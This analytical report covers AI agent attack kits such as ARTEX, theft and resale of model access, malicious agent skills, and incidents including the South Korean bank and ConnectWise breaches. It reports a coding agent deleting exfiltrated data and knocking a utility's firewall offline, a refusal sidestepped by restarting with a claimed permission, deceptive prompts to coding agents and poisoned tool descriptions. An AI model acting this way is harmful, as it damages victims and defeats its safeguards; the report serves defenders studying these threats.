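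This kind of theft can continue as long as the agents steal at least as much model credit as they spend. Check Point's costs suggest this isn't difficult, since the certificate campaign used at most about $1,500 of credit in two weeks, which a few business accounts might easily cover. Censys's scan is consistent with this, since 43 of the ARTEX hosts it found also ran software for pooling or reselling access to models.

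The records list hundreds of targets, but the agents may not have broken into all of them. Amazon couldn't verify every outcome, and the agents' own reports are unreliable, since they included cryptocurrency transfers that never happened. A claim to have found a working key is somewhat more believable, because an agent can test a key by sending a request and seeing whether a model answers. The test can still give a false result if the service is a decoy.

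Amazon attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China. Its reasons included simplified Chinese in the prompts, computers set to Chinese time and the choice of targets. It was also moderately confident that the kit was ARTEX, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*.

### Ninety-four actions in 12.7 minutes

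In December, Amazon published a broader study of a year of MadPot data, including one intrusion that it followed from start to finish. The decoy was a fake MCP server whose tools included one that handed out cloud credentials and one that ran commands, neither of which was publicly documented.

Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes the sequence. The visitor requested the list of tools and, 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, correctly called the one that supplied credentials. It tested these fake credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection to the machine. It then scheduled tasks to keep its access, mapped the storage and user accounts, and asked for a key to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. It tried five ways of removing the planted data, switching each time one failed. It took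 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

Amazon inferred that a model was at work by ruling out the alternatives, since it never observed one directly. A person would have needed hours to understand unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake. An ordinary script could have worked as fast but couldn't have used tools its author had never seen. The timing also looked like an agent's. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the one before, while the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed strategy.

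The inference that the visitor used a language model is good, but the first call is the weakest evidence for it. It came after 348 milliseconds, which is quick for a model to read the tool descriptions and write a call, and a script that searched the descriptions for words like "credentials" might have done the same. The visitor's five different attempts to remove the data are harder to explain without a model, particularly on an unfamiliar machine.

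It is less certain that the agent was working alone than that an agent was involved, because someone could type a new instruction in a pause of 30 to 68 seconds. Clubic reports that Amazon had only moderate confidence that the agent was autonomous, which seems about right.

Another decoy recorded an attacker using a team of agents to guess passwords, look for open ports and think up cryptocurrency frauds. The agents posted their findings in a chat channel and consulted one another about what to do next. In August, an intruder attempted the poisoning attack described earlier, trying to plant false tool descriptions in a decoy MCP server with hidden instructions for any agent that connected. No agent loaded the descriptions, and the intruder seems to have been practising.

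### What decoys attract

According to Infobae, the study also found that attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technologies rose by about 80%. The median time before someone tried an AI exploit on a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

These numbers count attempted attacks on AI systems, and a single busy program can make millions of attempts. People and ordinary scripts also carry out such attacks, and it is unknown how many of the attempts came from agents. The rise shows that AI applications had become much more attractive targets, as one would expect if attackers wanted other people's keys and computing power to run their agents.

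Decoys also catch some attackers more readily than others. ARTEX doesn't try to hide by default, and its rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages of an attack stand out in a target's records, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found these frameworks conspicuous in general, observing that they interact with almost everything they come across. An agent like that will eventually touch a decoy, but a patient attacker who studies one company and leaves everything else alone probably won't. The centre also warned that developers may design future frameworks to be stealthier.

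## Forums and registries: the trade in tool kits and stolen model access

An internet scan finds a kit only after somebody has installed it. Researchers who read criminal forums can see people requesting and advertising kits earlier, though much of what they read is boasting. The forums are also where researchers can check Cisco's forecast that criminals will rent out agents able to carry out whole attacks.

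### Sixteen forums from February to August

The security company Bitsight tracked thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and counted mentions of various subjects, including older criminal subjects for comparison. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports how those counts changed over the period.

| Subject | Change in mentions |
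|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | Up by roughly 75% |
| Agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP, taken together | Up 67% |
| AI in general | Up 45% |
| Phishing | Down 8.5% |
| Branded criminal chatbots, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT | Down 8.7% |
| Ransomware | Down 49% |

Talk of agents, prompt injection and MCP rose 67%, while all talk of AI rose 45%, so these topics' share of AI talk grew by only about 15% (1.67 divided by 1.45). Talk of jailbreaking, already the biggest topic, grew faster. Prompt injection targets other people's agents, so only part of the 67% rise can be about attackers' own kits.

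Talk of branded chatbots fell by more than a third as a share of AI talk. The total amount also fell, but by about as much as talk of phishing, so that drop could just mean that the forums were quieter. The chatbots do have paying customers. A breach of WormGPT earlier in the year exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users.

Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply with requests, and some remove a model's safety behaviour themselves. There is evidence that open-weight models are used as well as discussed, since DeepSeek's models were the most common in the ten ARTEX databases that Check Point read.

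In other cases, a forum mention is weak evidence of use. Mentions of "vibe coding", or having a model write software that its user may not understand, more than doubled, but elite circles use the phrase as an insult. Forum members also discuss security news like everyone else. Bitsight's *AI Man-in-the-Middle* reports that a similar search of underground sources returned some clearly irrelevant results, and Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, calls the early talk of jailbreaking largely noisy and unverified. Counts also depend heavily on what a company collects. Another firm, Flashpoint, tracked over 1.5 billion illicit discussions in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*.

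This kind of count also misses closed channels. Ransomware talk fell by half in six months, but part of that fall probably came from police takedowns and from criminals moving to private groups, so it doesn't show that ransomware gangs lost half their business. If the more serious sellers of tool kits have moved too, the open forums now overrepresent beginners and people advertising to them. The security company Sophos observed forum members asking one another for help with basic setup, which is consistent with such a shift.

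Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), last updated in June, reports that attackers mostly used AI to speed up routine jobs, such as debugging code and translating messages to victims, and were not taking up fully autonomous hacking systems as expected. ARTEX came out a month after that update. Bitsight's count ended in August, so it includes only the first weeks of the spread that the scans recorded.

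### A scanning service that runs on the buyer's stolen keys

In Bitsight's study, the closest match to Cisco's forecast is MONST3R-AI, which a seller on a restricted forum markets as an autonomous penetration-testing platform. The buyer pastes in stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, sets a spending cap and supplies a list of targets. The seller provides the harness and tools but hosts no model, and so has no model bill. The buyer's stolen keys provide both the model access and the budget.

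The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 scanned hosts, but the figures come from his own dashboard and Bitsight couldn't verify them. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. That depends on what he counts as a finding, which can be anything from an outdated version number to a way into a company's network. The cryptocurrency thief that Check Point described had 230 findings but got no money from them. The claim is best read as advertising for a scanner, and even the seller's figures don't include a completed attack.

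A stolen key gives access to the same model as a paid one, and the model can still refuse requests, so Help Net Security's claim that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training looks overstated. The buyer does avoid having an account in their own name that the provider could ban.

Sellers' claims about their models have sometimes proved false. The makers of Xanthorox, a criminal AI service, advertised it as an independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on commercial ones. Other forum members posted demonstrations. One showed an agent finding a memory flaw in a program and drafting a plan to exploit it, and another used an agent that controls a web browser to get into a company's account on Notion, a service for shared documents. These demonstrations are more informative than a dashboard total, but each shows a single success that its author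 chose to post.

### How resellers get cheap model access

Criminals also sell stolen keys separately from tool kits. Google calls the theft of model access "LLMJacking." It found that one group breaks into companies and another runs what it calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access and resell it to subscribers. These services charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security.

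One LLM Mixer, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's analysts infer from the gap that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Google also saw someone supplying it with stolen keys, which is much better evidence than the price, because there are other ways to get tokens without paying. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes fraudsters who open new accounts for the free credits, let bills go unpaid, or pay by card and then reverse the charge. Poison Claude, a service that charges 5% to 15% of the official price, openly advertises that it pools accounts with bonus credits.

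When a reseller uses up free credits, the company that gave them away bears the cost, but charges on a stolen key fall on a customer who may not find out for days. In some cases that Mandiant handled in 2026, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and the worst totals reached $1 million. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. These cases were bad enough for a company to call in Mandiant, so the typical theft is presumably smaller. In several of the cases, the intruders turned on AI services that had been off, so a company can be billed for an attacker's agents even if it doesn't use AI itself.

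Theft is harder to notice where heavy use is normal. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, had an API key stolen after a researcher left an app exposed, and the thief used it for three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR couldn't easily tell the thief's traffic from its own evaluations. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so the $600,000 in the headline is what a customer would have paid for them.

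### One month of an agent's running costs

Jet Night's figures show roughly how theft shifts an agent's costs to the victim. The person supplying the keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call, a high price that suggests long texts or an expensive model.

Suppose an attacker's agent attacks one target a day, taking 100 steps per target and calling the model once per step. In a 30-day month it makes 3,000 calls, worth $6,000 at $2 a call.

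| How the attacker gets the model | He pays | Key's owner pays |
|---|---|---|
| His own account, charged by the call | $6,000 | Nothing |
| A $60 subscription supplied by stolen keys | $60 | $6,000 |
| A key he stole himself | Nothing | $6,000 |

The subscription pays for itself after 30 calls, less than a third of the way through the first attack. The 500,000 calls would have supplied about 167 such customers for a month, who would have paid Jet Night $10,000 in total. On these assumptions, the criminals earn about one cent for each dollar the victim loses, which is still profitable if they get the keys for free.

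This weakens the case for controlling tools. In the earlier example of a criminal who doesn't mind failing, withdrawing the best tools raised his model cost per success from $17 to $29. At a hundredth of the price, it rises from 17 cents to 29 cents. The increase is still about 70%, but an extra 12 cents would put him off very few targets. He still has to pay for servers and spend some time, so his total costs fall by less than a factor of a hundred.

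Resold access has drawbacks, however. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled the keys. A reseller can also advertise a leading model but deliver a cheaper one, and he can read everything the customer's harness sends, including targets and stolen data. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) lists these risks and reports that a configuration error at Poison Claude let researchers at the identity company Okta see that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. This count measures demand better than any advertisement, though many of the customers may only want cheap help with programming or live where the models aren't sold.

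Attackers who use cheap models have less need for any of this. Check Point's certificate thief used about 36 billion tokens, which would have cost him at most $1,500 at DeepSeek's official prices. The same tokens would have cost $3,600 at the LLM Mixers' lowest price, though a reseller might charge less by discounting reread text, as DeepSeek does. Stolen access is mainly worth buying for the expensive hosted models, or for someone who can't open an account.

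Attackers who steal keys themselves avoid paying a reseller, who might also look into what they are doing. Amazon's decoys recorded one key-hunting campaign. Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026) reports another, in which the security company CloudSEK found that a group had stolen more than 50,000 credentials in ten days in November. The group used victims' paid AI subscriptions and cloud accounts to find and attack more servers.

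### The 900,000 skills that ESET scanned

Between March and May 2026, the security company ESET (2026) scanned almost 900,000 skills from public registries. The table gives its running totals and the shares calculated from them.

| | At the start | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unique skills scanned | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious | About 10,000 (17%) | Over 25,000 (3%) |
| Blocked as malicious | About 600 (1%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

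The number of suspicious skills more than doubled and the number of blocked ones rose fivefold, but the number scanned rose fifteenfold, so both shares fell steeply. Ordinary skills may have been multiplying faster than bad ones, or ESET may have started with the riskier registries. The totals show that attackers had more bad skills to choose from, but not that skills were becoming more dangerous on average.

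ESET first separates skills that look harmless from those that need closer analysis, then tags the files and scripts by what they can do. Of the skills it analysed further, 84% run commands without the user starting them, 31% download other people's tools, 31% hide some of what they do and 6% load login credentials. Many useful skills do some of these things. ESET considers certain combinations riskier, especially when the purpose is unclear, but its report gives no score or fixed rule for when a suspicious skill is blocked.

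One example suggests that the line between grey-area and blocked skills is partly a matter of judgment. In a post from earlier in 2026, ESET described a skill that uses the user's key to rate videos with Google's Gemini. ESET put the skill in a grey area because its author could later change it to steal the key. The later report lists what appears to be the same skill as blocked, for much the same reason. So "blocked" can include a skill that could turn harmful but hasn't yet.

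The 3,000 blocked skills also include both skills for attackers and skills that attack their users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* draws this distinction, but ESET doesn't divide its count that way. ESET found one planted skill, a poisoned tool that fetched weather forecasts while a hidden program stole the user's keys and login tokens. In February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw within a few days, disguised as helpful automation. People who plant skills often publish dozens based on the same trick, so the 3,000 may come from far fewer authors.

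The skills that would help an attacker are those ESET calls red-teaming skills, after the practice of imitating an attacker to test defences. They instruct an agent to attack Active Directory, collect credentials and keep high-level access, using well-known security programs. Some go well beyond their authors' stated purpose of administration or teaching. ESET acknowledges that authorised testers can use such tools legitimately but warns that even low-skilled attackers could easily abuse them. That is plausible, given how much dos Santos's harness, which included similar instructions, helped his agents. But he didn't test the instructions separately, and ESET counted the skills without measuring their effect.

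*Technical Report* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, about 40 times ESET's final share of blocked skills. The two figures measure different things, because a skill can have such an issue without its author meaning any harm. Manual review confirmed that at least eight malicious skills were still publicly available when the study was published.

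Attackers who get tools from these registries can also become victims. In a campaign called FakeGit, criminals set up roughly 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malware, and more than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers. Members of the forums that Bitsight monitors have been analyzing the campaign, whether to copy it or to avoid falling victim to it.

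## Incident reports: what the tool kits did in real intrusions

Incident reports can help show whether a tool kit would get into a working company, which a seller's dashboard can't. Investigators have the victim's records and sometimes files that the attacker forgot to protect. But their reports overrepresent intrusions that succeeded or were easy to notice, because victims who notice nothing don't call investigators.

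### A 17,550-line program in Mexico

The earliest case is a series of breaches of Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, which the security company Gambit investigated. The attacker had a custom program of 17,550 lines. A few years ago, that length would have suggested a team or a very patient programmer, since one person writing 100 finished lines a day would need about eight months. A coding agent can produce that much code in a small fraction of the time, so the length is no longer good evidence of the attacker's skill or staff.

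The breaches ended five months before ARTEX came out. The attacker had his own program, so withdrawing a public kit would not have taken it away from him, however much or little it contributed.

### Two credential thefts in the spring

One case in Google's September tracker dates from the second quarter of 2026, when an attacker used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. Mandiant investigated it at an organisation whose cloud systems the attacker had taken over. Help Net Security reports that the attacker ran the agents from those systems, so their traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses. After the attacker gave them instructions, the agents planned the campaign, built the software, managed the scans, repaired faults and switched between addresses without further help.

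The six hours cover planning, building and running the campaign, but not the break-in that gave the attacker somewhere to run it. The figure therefore measures how fast agents can put together a scanning operation on stolen machines, which is much easier than breaking into a chosen company.

In August, Gambit described a similar but slower operation, one of three unrelated cases in Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. Between 5 April and 23 May, the operation, called Zerofot, collected 2,975 keys and other credentials, about 60 a day, from 1,742 machines. Its operator had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, build a scanner, after giving Codex a false account of its purpose. The scanner looked for files that people had left open to the internet, searched them for credentials and tested each credential against the service it belonged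 to, none of which requires a language model once the program exists.

Zerofot's sixty credentials a day may not be comparable to the thousands taken in six hours, because Zerofot's total includes only credentials that passed the test. An untested haul can shrink a lot once it is checked, as it did in the certificate theft that Check Point described.

### The firewall at an Australian utility

In Gambit's second case, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, during break-ins at six organisations in late June. Gambit evidently had records of the sessions, since it recounts what the operator asked and what Claude did in response.

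The operator already had access to the victims' systems. Claude read the results of network surveys for him and picked out the machines worth attention. At one victim, he asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked the live production database and the store of client documents highest. Claude then copied two databases. The operator exfiltrated one copy, and Claude deleted that copy from the victim's server. At another victim, Claude refused to continue because it was working on a live system without confirmed permission. It complied in a new session after the operator claimed to have permission.

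At an Australian energy utility, Claude tried to change a firewall's settings. When its commands failed, it downloaded the firewall's whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version, after which nobody could reach the firewall. A ransomware operator gains nothing from an outage at that stage, because it brings the victim's engineers to the equipment he is tampering with. The damage occurred because the agent kept trying after the normal method failed, and that persistence also makes agents useful to attackers. At a utility, a mistake like this could in principle do more harm than the theft.

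The third case, RAGE, is an attack framework that takes over badly protected servers and uses them to mine cryptocurrency for its operator. A model seems to have written most of the code, and a DeepSeek model advises the operator while the framework runs. In one instance, the operator found cloud credentials in an exposed database and used them to get into the victim's wider cloud systems.

Gambit's three attackers used models in different ways: to write a scanner, to give advice, and to carry out commands. Only the ransomware operator clearly had an agent acting inside his victims' networks, so counting all three cases as "AI attacks" would hide how they differed.

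### The South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial institutions and stole customer data. At least nine banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local reports, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). The American security company CrowdStrike investigated and found a server running ARTEX with a directory that anyone could open. A file there referred to a second server, in Hong Kong, which had more open directories. These contained the attacker's Claude Code session histories, ARTEX's configuration and his agent's memory files, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026).

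ARTEX searched for flaws and broke into one bank's service for financial brokers to check the progress of loan applications and another bank's system for supporting employees' work on their phones. The human supplied written instructions in Chinese for penetration testing. He also asked where people sell stolen Korean data, and he had an agent write him a résumé that presented the campaign's results, for a job as a security researcher.

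News reports widely described this as an attack with Claude, which blurs the difference between a harness and a model. ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek's v4.1-flash, probably through a reseller. The attacker also ran other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, in some Claude Code sessions. CrowdStrike lists Claude among the models he used, but Anthropic ordinarily wouldn't see the sessions that ran on other models.

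The FBI later put the number of people whose data he took at about 67,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) gives 40,000 for Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 for Shinhan Bank. Kookmin Bank reported 119, which leaves roughly 1,900 people at the other institutions. iAfrica (2026) assigns all 67,000 to Shinhan, Kookmin and Hana, which can't be right if Yegaram alone lost 40,000. The total may still change, since The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reported in October that nobody had confirmed the full extent of the breaches.

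Based on the Chinese prompts and the use of ARTEX, CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. The prompts are reasonable evidence of the attacker's language, but ARTEX is poor evidence because anyone could download it. The résumé contained the personal details of a 26-year-old in Guangdong, but CrowdStrike couldn't tie them definitively to the attacker. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the man denied involvement and said that someone had stolen his identity.

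### ConnectWise: how many customers?

ConnectWise, an American company, sells software to the outside IT firms that run smaller businesses' computers. Its Cloud Backup product copies a client's email, files and chats, so it needs standing permission in the client's tenant (the client's area of Microsoft 365). A single credential worked in every tenant that had granted the permission, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). Attackers obtained that credential in October 2026, and ConnectWise hasn't explained how.

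Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and says the group used ARTEX. ConnectWise agreed with this attribution but relied partly on information from Microsoft, so its agreement adds little independent evidence. Huntress, a security company that monitors smaller businesses, investigated separately before anyone had named a culprit.

Reports of the damage range from 162 tenants to more than 2,250 because the two companies counted different things.

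| Figure | Counted by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2,250 | Microsoft | Tenants that the group tried to sign in to |
| Almost 1,000 | Huntress | Tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address |
| Over 300 | Huntress | Tenants among these where a sign-in succeeded |
| 162 | Huntress | Tenants with confirmed unauthorised sign-ins by the evening of 16 October |

The largest number counts attempted sign-ins, going by Microsoft's wording, but the attempts seem to have become access in the retelling. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". CyberScoop reported Microsoft's phrase as "to reach", and Infosecurity Magazine (2026), summarising the FBI's alert, wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" that many.

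The 162 is an early, partial count of successes. Within days Huntress had found more than 300, and it can see only some of the affected tenants. If the tenants it can see are typical, about 30% of Microsoft's 2,250, or nearly 700, would have had a successful sign-in. This is a guess. Microsoft is best placed to give an actual count, but it didn't say how many customers the group compromised.

Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the group opened or took anything. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* says hackers broke into the 300 organisations, which is fair if signing in without permission counts as breaking in. Huntress also saw ConnectWise's applications give themselves administrator roles in about 50 organisations, but thinks ConnectWise's own automation probably did this.

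It described clearly hostile changes in only one or two tenants. In one, an application took the highest administrator role and within about five minutes planted credentials, valid until 2028, in two other trusted applications. One of those applications belonged to Huntress, which removed the credential. Microsoft found follow-up activity in "multiple" customers' tenants, so the number is higher than two, but no one has published the exact figure.

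The losses are therefore mostly unknown. The credential would have let its holder read and change live mail and files. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) points out that ConnectWise can't see into its customers' tenants, so it can't tell them whether anyone did. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had touched the stored backups. The customers' most certain loss was the backup service, which ConnectWise switched off on 17 October and was still restoring more than a week later.

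### What ARTEX did for Storm-0940

Microsoft says ARTEX sped up the group's scanning, password guessing and misuse of the stolen application access. The password guessing ran from 10 to 14 October against 327 accounts at eight organisations. It produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes, and the systems locked out almost 98% of the activity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Failures peaked at 2,900 a minute.

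Microsoft gives the same rate, 2,900 a minute, for the attempts on the 2,250 tenants. At that rate, one attempt at every tenant would take 47 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with Huntress's record of a 141-minute sweep on the morning of 15 October, with sign-ins a few seconds apart. Spreading 2,250 attempts over 141 minutes gives one every 3.8 seconds, which fits Huntress's description. Unless the group happened to reach the same rate twice, Microsoft probably applied the peak rate of the failed guessing to the successful sweep. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) is one of the few reports to distinguish the failed guessing from the successful sweep.

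The sweep also moved through the tenants in a fixed order, which Huntress took as a sign that a script was working down a list. In the tenants where Huntress could see what happened next, it found the behaviour "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate", as ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports. This is compatible with Microsoft's account, since an agent can write and run a script. But a person with the same credential could also have written one, in an afternoon at most. The attack reached so many companies because one credential opened all their tenants. If agents made a decisive difference, it was probably in obtaining that credential, and nobody has explained how that was done.

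Speed wasn't decisive in the sweep either. The attackers started at 06:13 UTC on 15 October, and ConnectWise cut off access almost 47 hours later, at about 05:00 on 17 October, so the attackers could have gone nearly twenty times slower and still finished.

### The FBI alert and the three-hour figure

The FBI reported in an alert on 13 November that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against targets in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. It named the Korean banks and ConnectWise among the victims, and said some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access (administrator-level control) in under three hours.

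That figure almost certainly comes from Microsoft. Microsoft wrote in its 21 October post on Storm-0940 that in several instances "the time from initial targeting to privileged access was less than 3 hours". The FBI used nearly the same words three weeks later. On 25 November Microsoft repeated the figure in a longer analysis of ARTEX, which @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026) summarises. The FBI may have cases of its own, but until it describes them, these three publications are best counted as one company's observation of one group.

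"Several instances" is also weak evidence of the usual time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) changed this to "often", a stronger claim. Microsoft says most of the group's targeting failed, and the successful attempts were presumably against the weaker targets, which almost any method would have breached quickly.

Judging whether three hours is fast requires a comparison with attackers who had no kit. In its yearly threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, but does not say whether the group used agents. That time is also measured from a later starting point, because a group that has taken over an account has already done much of what Storm-0940 needed its three hours for. Any attacker can move fast with a leaked credential that works. In one case in Microsoft's November analysis,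 an attacker was taking data from a store of secret keys five minutes after starting to search public code for leaked credentials.

The closest thing to a fair comparison is still dos Santos's experiment on a practice network, where his harness made Opus 4.8 about three times as fast. But the experiment had several flaws, and because both versions were agents, it doesn't show how much faster either was than a competent person.

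### Skill, or hours of work

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that the Korean attacker's capabilities were not particularly sophisticated but had proved effective. The FBI says more generally that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once.

Another explanation for the attacker's success is that the targets were easy. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding overlooked systems, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services that get less attention than a company's main products. The Korean broker service and staff system fit that description. The agents in Check Point's ten databases also relied mostly on ordinary weaknesses, and Zerofot relied on files that people had left open. Someone with limited skill who found these weaknesses could have exploited many of them before language models existed.

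Finding simple flaws takes time, though, and the kit may supply that time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank has 50 systems facing the internet, one of which has a simple flaw, and a person needs two hours to check each system. On average he finds the flaw after 51 hours. Nine such banks would take him about 460 hours, or more than eleven working weeks, while the Korean campaign lasted perhaps two weeks. Someone could therefore get results that look like skill by having agents do dull work that he could have done himself, but he would be no better at attacking a bank without such a flaw.

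The identity of the kit's users supports the same conclusion. Microsoft lists Storm-0940 and at least five other groups, some of them state-backed, that had added ARTEX to their tools by November. Storm-0940 has operated since 2021 and was already guessing passwords and planting credentials in trusted applications. It hardly needed a kit to learn those methods, but it could well use one to apply them to hundreds of organisations at once.

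Some of the evidence for the Korean attacker's limited skill is also ambiguous. He left his directories open, but that could reflect carelessness rather than inability, and the operators of Recon and exploit_agent did the same. The Korean security company Logpresso found signs that the suspect had belonged to a group that knocks websites offline for money, which would mean he wasn't a beginner.

The ransomware operator is a better example of a model supplying knowledge, because he had to ask the model which of a victim's databases mattered. But he got into eight organisations in all, and Gambit can't know what he would have worked out for himself.

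None of these investigators compared their attacker with a similar one who had no kit. Storm-0940 is the best candidate for such a comparison, because Microsoft has tracked it for five years and ARTEX appeared only in July 2026. Microsoft could check whether the group attacked more organisations each month than in the previous year, got into a larger share of them or took less time. Other things also changed over that period, including the models and perhaps the group's orders, but a large jump soon after the group adopted the kit would be hard to explain by those changes alone.

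### Many targets, few of them breached

The number of targets is the strongest sign that the kits made a difference. iAfrica reports that, according to CrowdStrike, a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. In a separate Korean case, police arrested seven people over attacks, mostly with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records. Japanese investigators found the kit on six foreign servers used to target around 80 businesses, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*.

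Vapor Panda's known success rate is about 4.5%. That would discourage spies who had to work through each target by hand, but with agents the failures, at least 191 of them, took little effort, so the group could tolerate them like the theoretical criminal who doesn't mind failing. If it had attacked only 40 organisations by hand at the same success rate, it would have got into about two.

But long target lists are older than agents. Ordinary scanners have always been able to probe thousands of machines for one known flaw, and Zerofot's 1,742 victims came from a program of that kind. An agent can also examine each target separately and try something suited to it. A count of targets doesn't distinguish this from ordinary scanning, so it would be more useful to know how many organisations were targeted individually in this way.

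Alongside the main sweep, Huntress saw targeted attempts on 16 tenants in policy, national security, trade and critical minerals, the kinds of organisations a state-aligned group would want to reach. All of them failed, mostly because the targets didn't use ConnectWise's product, so the stolen credential gave no access to them.

### Noise

In most of these cases the kits made the attackers easier to notice. Storm-0940's tens of thousands of guessing attempts locked accounts. The ransomware operator's agent made a firewall unreachable and left descriptions and labels on victims' systems that could give the attack away. Microsoft's November analysis calls ARTEX's bursts of traffic the most reliable sign of the kit.

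When attackers did stay hidden, they relied mainly on things they had stolen or rented. The credential thief Mandiant described worked from his victim's cloud addresses, the Korean attacker went through nine relay servers, and the ConnectWise sweep used an application that every target had already approved. An agent can manage these ways of hiding, but people used all of them before agents existed.

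The FBI accepts that ARTEX is noisy but argues that its speed leaves defenders little time to react. Defenders had more time in the ConnectWise case. The address used for the sweep of 15 October had also been used to guess passwords at four law firms over the previous two days. A defender who recognised the noise and passed the address on could have given ConnectWise's customers at least a day's warning.

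## Controls on tools: withdrawal, closed source and customer checks

Autumn-27, the developer of ARTEX, took the kit's code off GitHub on 8 October 2026. On 15 October, Storm-0940 began using it to sweep through the tenants of ConnectWise customers. The group may already have had a copy, or it may have got one from somebody else. Withdrawal is the most direct control an author has over a kit, but here it failed to stop a state-aligned group. It is much harder to tell whether the withdrawal stopped anyone else.

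### Seventy-four days on GitHub

Autumn-27 posted ARTEX on 26 July, and attackers were using it by August. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that, according to Censys, the Korean banks' attacker had left his directories open to the internet by mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike described the attacks on 7 October. The developer withdrew the kit on 8 October.

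ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, announced that the tool would become closed source, with no more public versions or maintenance, and gave "the misuse of the tool" as the reason. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the developer also opposed illegal use of the software and accepted no responsibility for it, but did not explicitly mention the banks.

By then the project had more than 12,000 forks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The fork count doesn't measure users or copies, because many people fork a GitHub project as a bookmark and never run it, and downloading the code doesn't create a fork. Still, thousands of other people's accounts held the code, and GitHub leaves forks in place when the owner of a public project deletes the original.

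Phillips (2026), in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, reports that the FBI noted in its November alert that users were still uploading and updating forks of ARTEX. Archived copies, localised versions and a commercial version were also in circulation. A translation makes the kit easier to use for anyone who doesn't read Chinese, so for some attackers ARTEX may have improved after its withdrawal.

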